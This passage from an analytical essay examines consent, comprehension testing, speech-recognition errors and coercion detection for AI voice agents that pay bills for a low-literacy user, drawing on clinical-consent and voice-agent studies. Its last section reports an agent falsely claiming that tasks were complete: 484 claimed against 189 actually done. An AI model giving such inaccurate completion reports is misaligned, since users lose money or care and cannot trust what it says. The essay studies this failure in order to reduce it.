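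Some legal scholars want to go further and give users a right to loyalty. A human agent has to act for the principal's benefit and may not secretly profit from the job. Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposed a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data. Applied to AI agents, it would forbid Meena's agent from hiding a free way to pay because the agent's maker earns a commission on a different one. The duty suits Meena because it doesn't depend on her spotting the conflict of interest or understanding a notice about it.

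In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt is more cautious about borrowing from agency law. He thinks the law describes the problems well, but that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. A loyal agent can also make honest mistakes, such as mishearing Meena's customer number, so she would still need a refund rule. On a shared phone, the law would have to decide whether the agent owes its loyalty to her or to her husband, who pays for the service.

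### Consenting to the limit itself

Critics of this view say it doesn't solve the problem of consent, because Meena still has to agree to the limit. If she doesn't understand it, they argue, the agent has no permission for any of the payments that follow.

The current set-up process doesn't reassure them. FinTech BizNews' *BHIM Goes Live With UPI Circle Full Delegation* lists the steps for delegating to another person in BHIM, one of the UPI apps. The account holder taps through a menu, enters a contact and a payment address, chooses a type of delegation and a relationship, verifies the other person's identity, sets a monthly limit and an end date, picks a bank account and types her PIN. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* for Reserve Pay requires written help text on the payment and set-up pages but only recommends that merchants explain the scheme with an infographic, video or animation. An account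 holder who cannot read would probably hand the phone to a helper, who would then choose the limit meant to protect her from him.

Supporters reply that one simple rule is easier to explain than many transactions. Testing Meena on the amount, the payee and whether she can undo the payment for each monthly bill would take 36 questions a year. Testing her on the rule would take perhaps five, asked once: who gets paid, the monthly limit, that the agent won't ask before paying, how to cancel the rule, and when it expires. She could go through these with her sister when there is no rush, instead of the day before the company cuts off her power.

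I find most of this reply persuasive for a bill like hers,

 but a rule is also more abstract than a payment. "1,240 rupees, now" describes one event, whereas "up to 1,500 a month until you stop it" asks Meena to imagine months that haven't happened yet. A misunderstanding also repeats. If she wrongly approves one payment, she loses 1,240 rupees. If she misunderstands the rule, as much as 18,000 rupees could leave her account in a year.

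The end date therefore matters as much as the cap. BHIM lets an account holder delegate to another person for one month to five years. At the maximum of 15,000 rupees a month, five years covers 900,000 rupees, which is hard to treat as one simple decision. A first limit of 1,500 rupees for two months would be much easier to agree to. Meena would see two bills paid under it before deciding whether to renew, so she would know from experience what she was agreeing to.

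## Do spoken explanations and tests produce real understanding?

Suppose Meena agrees to the two-month limit after a careful explanation and answers every question correctly. Supporters of testing would take her answers as evidence that she understands, while supporters of a witness would say the explanation was enough without the questions. Both positions depend partly on how much people take in when someone explains a decision aloud, and on whether testing them adds anything. Medical researchers have studied this for decades, though nearly always for one large decision, whether to join a clinical trial.

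People often understand less of what they consent to than researchers hope. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 52% understood randomisation (assigning treatments by chance). About 67% understood the risks, but only 55% could name one. These figures had not improved in thirty years. People in low-income countries were less likely to know that taking part was voluntary and that they could leave, perhaps because they feared their doctor's disapproval. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), found that only a small minority of patients understood everything they had agreed to.

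### The Gambian trial

The most relevant experiment took place in the Gambia, and most of its participants had no schooling. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* describes how researchers randomly assigned 311 adults eligible for a malaria treatment trial to receive one of two explanations.

One group watched a 19-minute video in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof. Members of the trial team acted out the procedures while a voice-over explained them, and animations showed side effects that were hard to act, such as dark urine. The other group received the country's standard explanation: a field worker who spoke their language took 30 to 35 minutes to interpret an English information sheet aloud. Both groups then answered the team's recorded spoken questionnaire.

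On the first day, the median score was 64% in the video group and 40% in the other group. The video group also scored higher on repeat tests after 7, 14, 21 and 28 days. The researchers estimated that the median time for a score to fall below half its starting value was 67 days with the video and 41 days without it. Both figures are extrapolations, since nobody took the test after day 28.

The published numbers are inconsistent. In the video group, the median was 68% for men and 67% for women. The median of a whole group must lie between the medians of its two parts, so the overall figure should be 67% or 68%, not the published 64%. The medians by age, district and schooling are all above 64% too. According to the article's text, people with formal education scored higher, but in its table they scored lower in both groups.

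The reported *P* value of 0.042 is also oddly high. It means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 24. The middle half of the women's scores ran from 61% to 72% with the video and from 33% to 46% without it, and the men's ranges were just as far apart. A gap that large among 311 people should give a far smaller *P* value. The video probably helped, because the subgroup figures imply an even larger gain than the headline figures, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

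It is also unclear which part of the video helped. It had pictures and a fixed script in each language, while the field workers had to interpret the English sheet afresh for every person. Meena's agent can't show her pictures on a phone call, but it can play the same well-written Marathi explanation every time. If the script produced most of the gain, much of that gain might carry over to her. The same team made the video and the questionnaire, so the video may have covered the tested points unusually well.

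### What a thumbprint meant

On day 35, the Gambian researchers held group discussions with 119 of the participants, men and women separately. People generally agreed that signing or thumbprinting the form committed them to the research. One said that by putting your hand on the paper "you have promised to be part of the study".

Most of those who had heard the spoken explanation felt strongly that it was morally wrong to leave before the end, while most of those who had seen the video said they were free to go at any time. One person who saw the video had always thought the doctors would be angry with people who left early, and had learned otherwise from "the film".

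Most people in the spoken group couldn't describe any risks, while people in the video group could often name side effects. One man said the drug could make a person urinate *wonjo*, a dark red hibiscus drink. He put the risk in his own words, which is what teach-back is meant to bring out.

By then the participants had answered the questionnaire several times, including its questions about the right to withdraw. Asking people about a right evidently doesn't persuade them that they may use it. Someone can know the rules let her leave and still feel that leaving would break a promise, and a true-or-false question about the rules would not reveal this.

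Meena might likewise answer correctly that she can cancel her monthly payments, but feel that cancelling would be rude or dishonest after saying yes. The agent should tell her that she hasn't promised anything and that nobody will be angry if she stops. It could then ask, "If you wanted to stop next month, would anything make that difficult?" Her answer might also reveal that her husband would object, which the agent can't solve by explaining.

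### Trials that found no gain

Later trials did not find that videos improved understanding. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,535 Americans to an eleven-page text alone or to the text plus one of three videos, which featured a doctor, an actor playing a patient, or animation. The researchers tested 884 people who had agreed to join the study, and 84% to 87% of each group passed.

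*Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-minute video with a written form about a patient registry at a children's hospital in Toronto. Participants were not actually deciding whether to join the registry. The median score was 11 out of 12 with the video and 10 with the form, which the researchers treated as no real difference.

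*Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 921 young people in Zimbabwe. One group watched the video. The other group usually received a spoken explanation, as in the Gambia, with staff reading the information sheet aloud. Both groups averaged 25.4 out of 30.

A much smaller Ugandan study also found no clearly best method. *Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial* (Ditai, Kanyago and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of explaining a hand gel trial to 30 pregnant women. Researchers read the information aloud in the first week, used a flip chart with pictures in the second, and showed a video of someone reading like a newsreader in the third. Average scores two days later were 77, 85 and 93 out of 100, respectively. Each group had only about ten women, and they were not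 randomly assigned, so chance or differences between the women could explain these results. The article also reports the results inconsistently, with the flip chart scoring highest in the abstract and the video scoring highest in the table.

The studies differ in ways that could explain why only the Gambian one found a clear gain.

| Place | Participants | Alternative to the video | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
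| Gambia | Adults, about three-quarters without formal schooling | Staff interpreted an English sheet aloud | 26 questions, including nine open ones |
| United States | Adults online who could read English | Text, which every group received | Seven questions, with five needed to pass |
| Toronto | Patients aged 10 to 18 and their caregivers | Written form | 12 true-or-false questions |
| Zimbabwe | People aged 18 to 24, nearly all with secondary schooling | Staff usually read a sheet aloud | 30 questions, 26 of them closed |
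| Uganda | Pregnant women, half of whom had not finished primary school | Reading aloud, or a flip chart | A few factual questions |

The American and Canadian participants could read the text and mostly understood it well, so a video could not improve their scores much. Gouda and colleagues also tested only people who had agreed to join, which excluded the roughly 42% who had not, some of whom may have been confused. These trials are good evidence that a video adds little for competent readers, but they don't show how well Meena would understand a spoken explanation without being able to read the text.

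The Zimbabwean result is harder to dismiss. It may be because nearly all the participants had been to secondary school, or because staff could read out a fixed information sheet in Shona or Ndebele instead of interpreting from English. The second explanation would fit the idea that the script helped understanding more than the pictures did in the Gambia. The test was also easier to pass by guessing, since most of its questions had yes-or-no answers. No trial has varied these factors separately, so it's unclear which matters most.

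### Knowing a fact and applying it

The participants in Toronto answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, whether they had watched the video or read the form. Only about 35% correctly answered the remaining question, which was whether they themselves were eligible for the registry. Guessing would have given 50%, so many people probably shared a mistaken belief. Most participants were not eligible, but they may have assumed that nobody would explain a study to them unless they could join it.

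The Ugandan women also found some facts much easier than others. All 30 knew how many villages were taking part, but only 20 knew that they should notify the village health worker after giving birth, even though this affected them much more.

One question in each study is weak evidence, but it suggests a better way to test Meena's understanding. Asking "After you pay the bill, will you have enough for the rent?" makes her apply the amount to her own situation, while "How much is the bill?" only checks whether she remembers it. *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), a Romanian study of medical consent, lists the consequences of refusing a procedure among the things patients commonly misunderstand, which is another reason to ask Meena what she thinks will happen if she doesn't pay.

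Like other open-ended questions, these are hard to mark fairly. If Meena says she will borrow the rent from her sister, she may have understood perfectly and made a choice that the question's author didn't expect.

### Conversation and correction

Longer discussions seem to improve understanding more reliably than multimedia does. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent. Multimedia raised understanding scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the result was also consistent with no effect. Extended discussion raised them by 0.53 standard deviations according to the article's abstract and 1.03 according to its main text. Both figures are statistically significant, but they come from only four studies.

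In the trial closest to Meena's situation, cancer patients who received an extra phone call from an oncology nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for patients who had only the usual explanation. The call had no pictures, so speech alone can evidently improve understanding. But the patients had already received information in other ways, and a nurse can notice hesitation and adjust the explanation. In another trial, in Vellore in southern India, parents who had a group discussion with a nurse scored 73%, the same as parents who had individual counselling.

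Nishimura and colleagues found only three studies that tested a quiz or questioning with feedback. In one, older volunteers who made mistakes on a quiz could repeat it up to three times. They scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others, but some may have just memorized the answers by repeating the quiz. In the other two, staff questioned patients with mental illness during the explanation and told them the right answers. Their scores were about ten percentage points higher than without the questions, but with only 24 and 32 people in the comparisons, neither gain was statistically significant. This is too little evidence to tell whether correction works.

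Several multimedia methods improved later recall even where they had not improved scores on the first test. Remembering matters more for Meena's standing limit than for an immediate payment, because she needs to remember for weeks that the agent won't ask before each payment.

Nishimura and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to people who cannot read. The same caution applies to an early trial in which an interactive computer character explained a consent form. In a comparison of only 18 people, scores were similar whether the computer character or a human explained the form. Both explanations worked better than having people read the form alone, but the reported benefit was among people with adequate health literacy.

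Research on teach-back is promising but mostly concerns tasks other than consent. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) found only a few preliminary trials in surgical consent, with positive results. Studies also used the name “teach-back” for different procedures. Much of the wider evidence concerns patients learning about their illness or medicines. One analysis linked teach-back at hospital discharge to 45% fewer readmissions within 30 days, but its selection of trials carried a high risk of bias. In a study of heart-failure patients, knowledge improved straight after teach-back, but the effect weakened with time. A preliminary study, *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, reports better understanding of risks and benefits, and its researchers call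 for larger studies.

*Electronic informed consent* (Mazzochi, Dennis and Chun, 2023) reviewed twelve studies and concluded that electronic methods may improve understanding and recall. The twelve include the Gambian and Ugandan studies, so the review partly repeats their evidence.

Staff also use teach-back much less than they think. In a study that Seely and colleagues describe, trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood. Earlier recordings of 82 real consent discussions showed that staff had failed to do so in nearly 83% of them. An agent would have a clear advantage because its designers could make it use teach-back every time. The trials barely address whether it could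 respond to a confused answer as well as a nurse does.

### A voice agent in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar

Women much like Meena talked to a voice agent in a field study. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) surveyed 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, 38% of whom had no formal schooling. The ten questions began with the woman's age and ended with who decides whether she will have another child.

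Each woman answered through a paper interview, a web form, or one of four voice systems. The plain phone agent read out the questions and repeated any that got an unclear answer. A redesigned agent asked for consent more explicitly and often reminded women that they could skip a question or stop. It also used respectful greetings, spoke more slowly and reassured women who hesitated. A final version added gender-matched voices, local forms of address and small acknowledgements such as "hmm". Local health workers helped choose the voices and the wording.

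On average, women answered 46% of the questions in the paper interview, 74% with the plain phone agent, 83% with the redesigned one and 89% with the final version. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

Clearer consent wording may have kept women in the survey, but the greetings, speed and reassurance changed at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. Maurya also didn't assign the methods at random. Each of 21 local volunteers used one method with fifteen women, and practical constraints determined who used which method. Completion varied little between volunteers using the same method, so it is less likely that a few good volunteers explain the results. This doesn't rule out differences between the groups.

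The study also measured how many questions women answered, not whether they answered truthfully or understood what they had agreed to. They may have continued because the reminders made them feel safe, or because it felt rude to hang up on a friendly voice. A friendly voice could likewise make Meena more willing to admit that she is confused, or to approve a payment she doubts.

None of the women knew that the voice was an AI system. Maurya explains that conveying this properly might have required extra training, and acknowledges that withholding it limited their consent. Meena needs to know that she is talking to a machine before she gives an agent access to her money, because "I understand" means something different when a machine says it. If she thinks she is talking to a bank clerk, she may expect a person to notice an odd payment. A comprehension check should therefore include the question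 "Who are you talking to?"

### From a clinical trial to an electricity bill

The finding that applies best to AI agents is that people in many countries, with very different levels of schooling, have agreed to clinical trials without understanding important parts of them. This supports the factual claim behind testing, that people can agree to something without understanding it.

The rates of misunderstanding found in trials are less likely to apply to payments. Meena has paid bills before, and an ordinary payment involves nothing as unfamiliar as randomisation, so she would probably understand "1,240 rupees to the electricity company" more often than trial participants understand a placebo. The facts about cancelling are more like those about withdrawing from a trial, since both concern permission that someone may later want to take back, and people may hesitate to do so for the same reasons.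 Sharing her health information also resembles trial consent more closely than paying a bill does.

The gains from longer discussion are also uncertain for an agent. A nurse's extra call might correct several misunderstandings about a cancer trial, while Meena may be likely to get only one fact about a payment wrong. A single question could be enough if the agent identifies that fact, but even a long conversation might add very little if it asks about the wrong one.

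A trial participant normally decides once whether to join, but Meena may hear the same questions every month. She could come to understand the payments better through experience, or she could learn which answers make the agent continue, and the consent trials can't show which would happen. The Gambian estimates are for scores on a long questionnaire, so they don't show when she would forget a particular rule. They do suggest checking her understanding again when the limit comes up for renewal, rather than relying on answers from months earlier.

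Most importantly, these studies score people's answers, not the quality of their decisions. Meena could fail a question about when a payment becomes final but still refuse every payment she doesn't want. She could also answer correctly and then approve a wrong payment out of habit. Researchers studying an agent could measure those decisions directly.

### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could recruit people who cannot read and already use a phone agent to pay bills, then randomly assign them to one of four versions of the payment call for six months. Everyone would hear the same recorded explanation in their own language. The first group would then say yes or no. The second would do the same with an independent witness on the line who could interrupt. The third would answer open questions, and after any mistake they would be corrected and asked a new question. The fourth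 would hear the explanation again, with as much extra time as the third group, to separate the effect of testing from that of a longer call.

The researchers would tell participants beforehand that some calls might contain deliberate mistakes and that nobody would lose money. In the first and sixth months, the agent would propose one payment that clearly differed from the person's request, such as one to the wrong company. The main result would be how many people stopped it. The next day, an interviewer who didn't know which version each participant had used would call and ask what they had agreed to, whether they could change it, and whether they would want to. The researchers would also count the correct payments that each version prevented.

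A study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% approved the wrong payment after a yes-or-no question and 45% did so after a test. These rates are invented, and a smaller difference would require more people. Warning participants about deliberate mistakes might also make them more alert than usual, so the comparison between groups would be more reliable than the rates themselves.

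The experiment could show whether testing protects people, but not whether someone who misunderstands has validly consented, which is a moral question. If the tested group stopped more wrong payments than the group with extra explanation in both months, that would be strong evidence for regular checks. If the advantage disappeared by the sixth month, it would make more sense to ask the questions only for new payees and large sums. If people with a witness did just as well, a designer could choose between testing and a witness based on cost, privacy and what users prefer.

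## Does the agent hear the user's answer correctly?

When Meena says that she lives in Jalna, the phone agent might record Jalgaon, another district in Maharashtra. It could also mishear an amount, a customer number, or her answer to "Do you want me to send the money?" All four views depend on the agent hearing her correctly. A comprehension check grades the transcript of her answer, and a spending cap protects her only if the agent heard the right figure when she set it. A witness could catch the mistake only if the agent says aloud what it has recorded.

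### From her voice to the form

FormBharo, the Hindi enrolment agent that Dalmia and colleagues are piloting in rural Maharashtra, turns each spoken answer into text, extracts the values and checks them against fixed rules. The agent treats about 0.6 seconds of silence as the end of an answer, so it can mistake a pause for the end, although it goes back to listening if the caller speaks again while it is still processing. If a value breaks a rule, the agent asks again. After a set number of failures it skips the question or, for essential fields such as the district, ends the call.

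While the first language model extracts the value, it produces a short acknowledgement such as *theek hai* ("all right"), which fills the pause. The agent says this whether it has recorded Jalna or Jalgaon, but Meena could reasonably take it to mean that the agent has understood her.

### What the benchmark measured

Dalmia and colleagues tested five speech recognisers and 11 language models on 960 simulated calls, built from 380 recordings. They tested three of the recognisers on whole forms. With perfect transcripts, the two best language models filled in every field correctly. With transcripts from Scribe v2, the recogniser the team chose, the median model got 91.84% of fields right, the model the team chose got 92.50%, and the best got 93.47%.

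The choice of speech recogniser mattered more than the choice among most of the language models. Ten of the 11 models were within about four points of each other on Scribe v2's transcripts, but switching to Nova-3 lowered the median to 85.50%. Nova-3 had made the fewest word errors by the usual count, but that count treats harmless differences in Hindi spelling as mistakes.

Accuracy on single answers was a poor guide to the finished form, as these results with Scribe v2 show.

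| Language model | Single turns handled correctly | Fields correct in the finished form |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.94% | 92.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.62% | 89.37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.94% | 91.50% |

The two scores count different things. A model fails a turn if it acknowledges the answer poorly or returns a value in the wrong format, but neither fault necessarily damages the form. With perfect transcripts, for example, Gemini 3 Flash handled 95.96% of turns correctly but completed every form. All its extraction errors were numbers returned as text, which the rules converted. Errors that the rules don't repair stay in the form and add up. Some also lead to further errors, as when a wrong answer about pregnancy sends the agent to the wrong questions.

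The rules can't repair a wrong value that looks right. A phone number with one wrong digit still has ten digits, and if the agent hears "Jalgaon" instead of "Jalna", it still has the name of a real district. To catch such mistakes, the agent would have to compare the value with information from outside the call. For instance, before paying the electricity bill, it could check that the customer number belongs to an address in Meena's village.

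### What 92% means for a whole call

An agent that gets 92% of fields right could still make at least one mistake in more than half of its forms. A pregnant caller whose clinic has a different phone number for her might answer nine questions. If each field is right with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the whole form is right with probability *a*⁹. That is about 46% at the median accuracy of 91.84%, just under 50% for the set-up chosen for the pilot, and 54% for the best set-up.

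The assumption that errors are independent is probably not quite true. A bad line or an unfamiliar accent is likely to cause several errors in the same call, which would leave more of the other forms error-free. Without the assumption, the same median accuracy could mean that anywhere from 27% to 92% of forms are error-free.

Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, checked how errors combine when voice agents collect missing details from simulated English-speaking callers. With three details to collect, 53% of calls were entirely correct. They would expect 46% if errors were independent, so that estimate was slightly too low in this case.

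Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. A misspelt clinic name may not matter, but one wrong digit in a WhatsApp number could send messages about Meena's pregnancy to a stranger.

FormBharo's results could overstate or understate performance on real calls. Five women aged 18 to 35, from two states, recorded scripted answers one at a time, whereas real callers give partial answers and change their minds halfway through. Each simulated call had at most one difficulty, such as background noise or fast speech, and the recordings had twice the sampling rate of the telephone audio that the live agent receives. But the team also made the test harder by choosing names that are hard to recognise and districts from outside the pilot state.

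Recognition accuracy also varies widely with where the caller lives. In *Voice of India* (2026), a test of speech recognition across the country, word error rates ranged from about 4% in one district to 44% in another. They were mostly below 10% in the Hindi-speaking belt and higher in north Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. Joshi, George and colleagues (2025) found in *Recognizing Every Voice* that existing recognisers performed poorly on rural women speaking Bhojpuri, whom earlier tests had largely ignored. Hindi benchmark results are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would understand Meena in Marathi.

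### Silent acceptance, read-back and targeted questions

FormBharo mostly accepts answers silently, and its benchmark marks a reply down for repeating the caller's answer. Accepting answers silently keeps calls short, but it removes Meena's only chance to hear that the agent has the wrong district. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that wrong data could delay or deny care, and say that large-scale use would need ways to confirm or correct what the agent has captured.

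| Method | What Meena hears after saying "Jalna" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | "All right. What is your clinic called?" | She can't correct a mistake she never hears |
| Full read-back | "You live in Jalgaon. Is that right?" | It adds a question to every answer, and she may say yes without listening |
| Targeted question | "Was that Jalna or Jalgaon?", but only if the agent is unsure | The agent may be sure and wrong |

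Ray and Barres provide the best comparison of silent acceptance with read-back. They looked at 347 details that agents had first captured wrongly. Only 10% ended up correct when the agent did not check them, compared with 26% when it read the detail back, 24% when it asked the caller to spell it, and 35% when it did both. The agents chose when to check, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

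Even 35% is low, and caller error doesn't explain it, because the simulated callers always corrected a wrong read-back and spelled accurately when asked. The agents often repeated the error or invented a new value instead of using the correction. When the instructions gave agents a fixed procedure (ask, spell or read back, correct, then confirm), the share of tasks they got right rose by 14 to 31 percentage points across quiet, noisy and interrupted calls. Each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

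Much of that procedure is no use to Meena, because someone who cannot read usually cannot spell. Spelling is still a standard remedy, and *τ-Voice* (2026), another test of phone agents, instructs its agents to ask customers for names letter by letter. Meena could instead say a phone number digit by digit, or choose between two place names that the agent says aloud. For a village with an unusual name, she could name the nearest market town.

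Targeted questions take less of her time. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that estimates, as each word arrives, whether hearing it again more clearly would change the transcript. The system then asks the speaker to repeat only the doubtful stretch ("I didn't catch what you said between…"), and a language model changes only those words. On recordings of English meetings, it removed 23% of word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repetition and 16% when the replies came from microphones close to the speakers. A language model that corrected the transcript without new audio removed 6%.

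Those gains required roughly five interruptions a minute, which few callers would tolerate. But the meetings were unusually hard to transcribe, with microphones far from the speakers and about 30% of words initially wrong, so a phone agent might need to ask far less often. Parashar and colleagues did not compare their method with reading everything back, and nobody in the study was answering live.

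Their system also looks only for errors that a clearer repetition would fix. If the name of Meena's village is unfamiliar to the recogniser, it may get the name wrong again when she repeats it. The team warns that people with under-represented accents might be interrupted more often. Ray and Barres found the opposite danger, too little checking. None of their agents checked more often with the caller voice it understood worst, and two of the three they examined closely didn't check about a third of the answers they captured wrongly.

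A targeted question is therefore reasonable for the name of a clinic but too risky for a payment, because the agent asks it only if it detects that it may have misheard. For a payment, the agent should always read back the amount, the payee and the customer number. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which any irreversible action without explicit confirmation is a critical failure. For the final answer, the agent should ask the user to say "send it" or "leave it", which are harder to confuse than a mumbled yes and no.

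### Televisions, relatives and other voices

Meena's kitchen is noisier than a recording session, and some noises disrupt agents much more than others. In the simulated calls of *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), agents completed about as many tasks with street noise (41.4%) as with clean audio (38.7%), but only 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Agents responded to the television or mistook it for the caller. Some of the set-ups ran without noise reduction, so a more carefully configured service might do better.

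A relative's speech is harder to filter out than a television's because it may be about the same payment. If Meena says, "Pay the new bill," and her mother-in-law calls across the room, "No, the old one," an agent that mistakes the two voices for one will conclude that Meena has corrected herself.

*Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how five existing models handle interruptions by a second person. The models responded as intended to between 19% and 24% of these interruptions. Telling one model that several people were in the room didn't get it to separate the voices. Training that model on interrupted speech raised its score from 24% to 83%, and from 17% to 60% on real recordings.

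The training could also backfire. An early version of the model identified interruptions by their wording, and treated 86% of test sentences spoken by one person as if someone else had cut in. An agent like that would ignore Meena when she herself said "No, the old one." Lee and colleagues reduced the error to 16% by adding training examples with the same words spoken in a single voice, so that the model had to detect a change of speaker.

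*Voice Agents* (2026) points out that recognising a voice is evidence of who spoke but doesn't authorise the agent to act. In one part of Xiong, Shen and colleagues' *MSI-Bench* (2026), someone asks for an action they have no authority to approve. The person who does have that authority is in the room and has approved the action, refused it or not yet decided, so the agent should act, refuse or check with that person accordingly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best system overall, got 76% of these cases right in English.

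The software that carries out the agent's requests may not catch the remaining errors. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's tools generally accept whatever the agent says about who made a request. If the agent attributes the mother-in-law's words to Meena, the payment system receives an instruction from Meena. A bank could reduce this risk by requiring Meena's PIN, but that would not help much if the whole household knows it.

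### A frightened or coached yes

Even a perfect transcript can leave out the most important evidence of whether the user consented voluntarily. If Meena's husband whispers "say yes" and she does, the transcript may contain only her yes. He could also whisper the answers to a comprehension check, and the agent would count them as hers.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four systems that process speech directly. Acting as a bank officer, the systems approved an 8,400-dollar transfer in 19 of 20 runs when the caller authorised it in a frightened voice. In another scenario, they signed up every caller whose agreement was plainly sarcastic. Three of the four could identify the fear or sarcasm when asked, so their main failure was not acting on what they heard. A pipeline like FormBharo's discards the tone of voice before it makes any decision.

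*VoxParity*, a larger test, keeps a caller's words the same and changes only the sound, for example by adding a second voice that coaches her. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) ran 28 systems on the test's 183 scenarios. When the sound called for a protective response, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. A system that worked from a transcript did so 58% of the time, and its speech recogniser had left 35 of the 36 second voices out of the transcript.

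When the four leading systems recognised panic or gasping, they followed the words alone in only 6% of cases. When they recognised quieter states such as confusion or resignation, they did so in 52%. This pattern is bad for Meena, because a woman who has given up arguing about money is more likely to sound resigned than terrified.

An explicit rule can help. When Bartelds and colleagues told their four systems not to rely on the words if the voice signalled distress or coercion, the systems referred the frightened caller to staff in 15 of 20 runs. But acting on every suspicion would cause many false alarms. In Mangla's tests, the four leading systems took a protective step on 18% of calls that needed none. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 callers in 1,000 are under pressure. At those systems' error rates, the agent would take a protective step for at most 7 of them and for about 178 of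 the other 990, so around 96% of its alarms would be false.

The voices in both studies were mostly synthetic, and people had checked only a minority of Mangla's clips, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, if the agent hears a suspicious sound, it should wait rather than refuse. It could offer to call back at a time Meena chooses, without saying why, because "You sound frightened" could put her in danger if the phone is on speaker. It also shouldn't take a calm voice as proof that she is free to refuse, since someone who has lived with pressure for years may sound ordinary.

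### A test with real callers

None of these studies measured how often an agent mishears people like Meena on their own phones at home. To find out, researchers could randomly assign women enrolling in a health programme to silent acceptance, full read-back or targeted questions. An interviewer who didn't know which version each woman had used would visit the next day and go through every field with her. The main result would be the share of forms without a harmful error. The researchers would also count extra questions, minutes and abandoned calls, and report the results by language and age.

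*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a useful addition: running the same task with both the original audio and a damaged copy. If the women agree, researchers could replay the women's recorded requests to the agent with a television or a second voice added, to separate the effect of the noise from the difficulty of the request. The paper's scoring counts a wrong order as a failure even if the agent later cancels it, and it also counts a lucky guess as a failure. Both rules suit payments, where a cancellation may come too late.

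Researchers can't put real pressure on anyone to test whether the agent detects coercion, but volunteers could act out coached calls to show whether it detects a whisper on an ordinary phone line. For real calls, the interviewer could ask each woman in private whether anyone had told her what to say, then check whether the agent had flagged her call. If the agent missed most of the women who reported pressure, the programme would need to offer everyone a private call-back before acting on a large or lasting decision, however willing they had sounded.

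## Can users notice when an agent reports a false result?

The agent tells Meena, "I have paid your electricity bill." It heard her correctly, and she understood what she was agreeing to. But the electricity company's website timed out before the payment went through, and the agent mistook the next page for a receipt, so it told her the same thing it would have said after a real payment.

This is a false completion report, in which the agent says a task is done when it is not, or not as the user wanted. It can do more harm than silence. If Meena had heard nothing, she might have asked her sister to ring the company, but now she has no reason to. The value of a spoken confirmation therefore depends on how often it is false and how many of the false ones she would catch.

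### A week with four blind and low-vision people

Before building Morae, the agent that pauses at unclear choices, Peng and colleagues had four blind and low-vision people spend a week using TaxyAI, an existing agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants worked in fields such as accounting and software engineering, and none had used such an agent before. They made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out, on 40 websites and apps. Two annotators then checked the screenshots and logs to see what the agent had actually done.

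The agent reported 484 of the tasks as complete. Only 189 of them were.

| What the annotators found | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task was complete and correct | 189 | |
| The agent failed to do it | 113 | It added the "cheapest" item to the cart without sorting by price |
| The request left out something necessary | 107 | The user gave no travel date, and the form kept its default |
| Several options fitted, and the agent picked one | 75 | Several sparkling waters shared the lowest price |

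Some of the other 295 reports may not have been false. Someone who asked for the cheapest sparkling water and got one of three at the same price may be happy with it. The share of completion reports that were false is 23% if only outright failures count and 61% if everything does.

On the stricter count, the agent got 33% of the 576 tasks right, and 39% of those it called complete. Hearing "completed" should therefore have made a user only slightly more confident that the result was right.

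Peng and colleagues don't report how many of the 295 the participants caught. In follow-up interviews, the researchers went through six tasks with each person, three of which had involved an unclear choice. In 95% of the cases where the agent had not asked about a choice, participants had not known that other options existed. It is unclear what this is a percentage of, since four people with three such tasks each makes only twelve cases, and no number out of twelve comes to 95%. The finding is easy to believe, because an agent that picks an option without asking rarely mentions the others.

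Participants also said that several tasks had seemed complete when the agent had failed. They could read a log of its steps, but the log seldom showed accurately whether a step had worked. These failures cost them no money because the researchers had instructed the agent not to complete high-risk steps such as checking out. People might check more carefully after a payment.

The ten people who later compared Morae with two other agents also rated how aware they were of the results of each agent's actions. The average rating was 2.6 out of 7 for TaxyAI, 4.6 for Operator and 6.4 for Morae. One participant said that with Operator they often felt unsure whether a change had taken effect. These ratings measure how well informed people felt, so a clear but false confirmation could also receive a high rating. Nobody compared the ratings with what people knew.

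### Errors that sound like success

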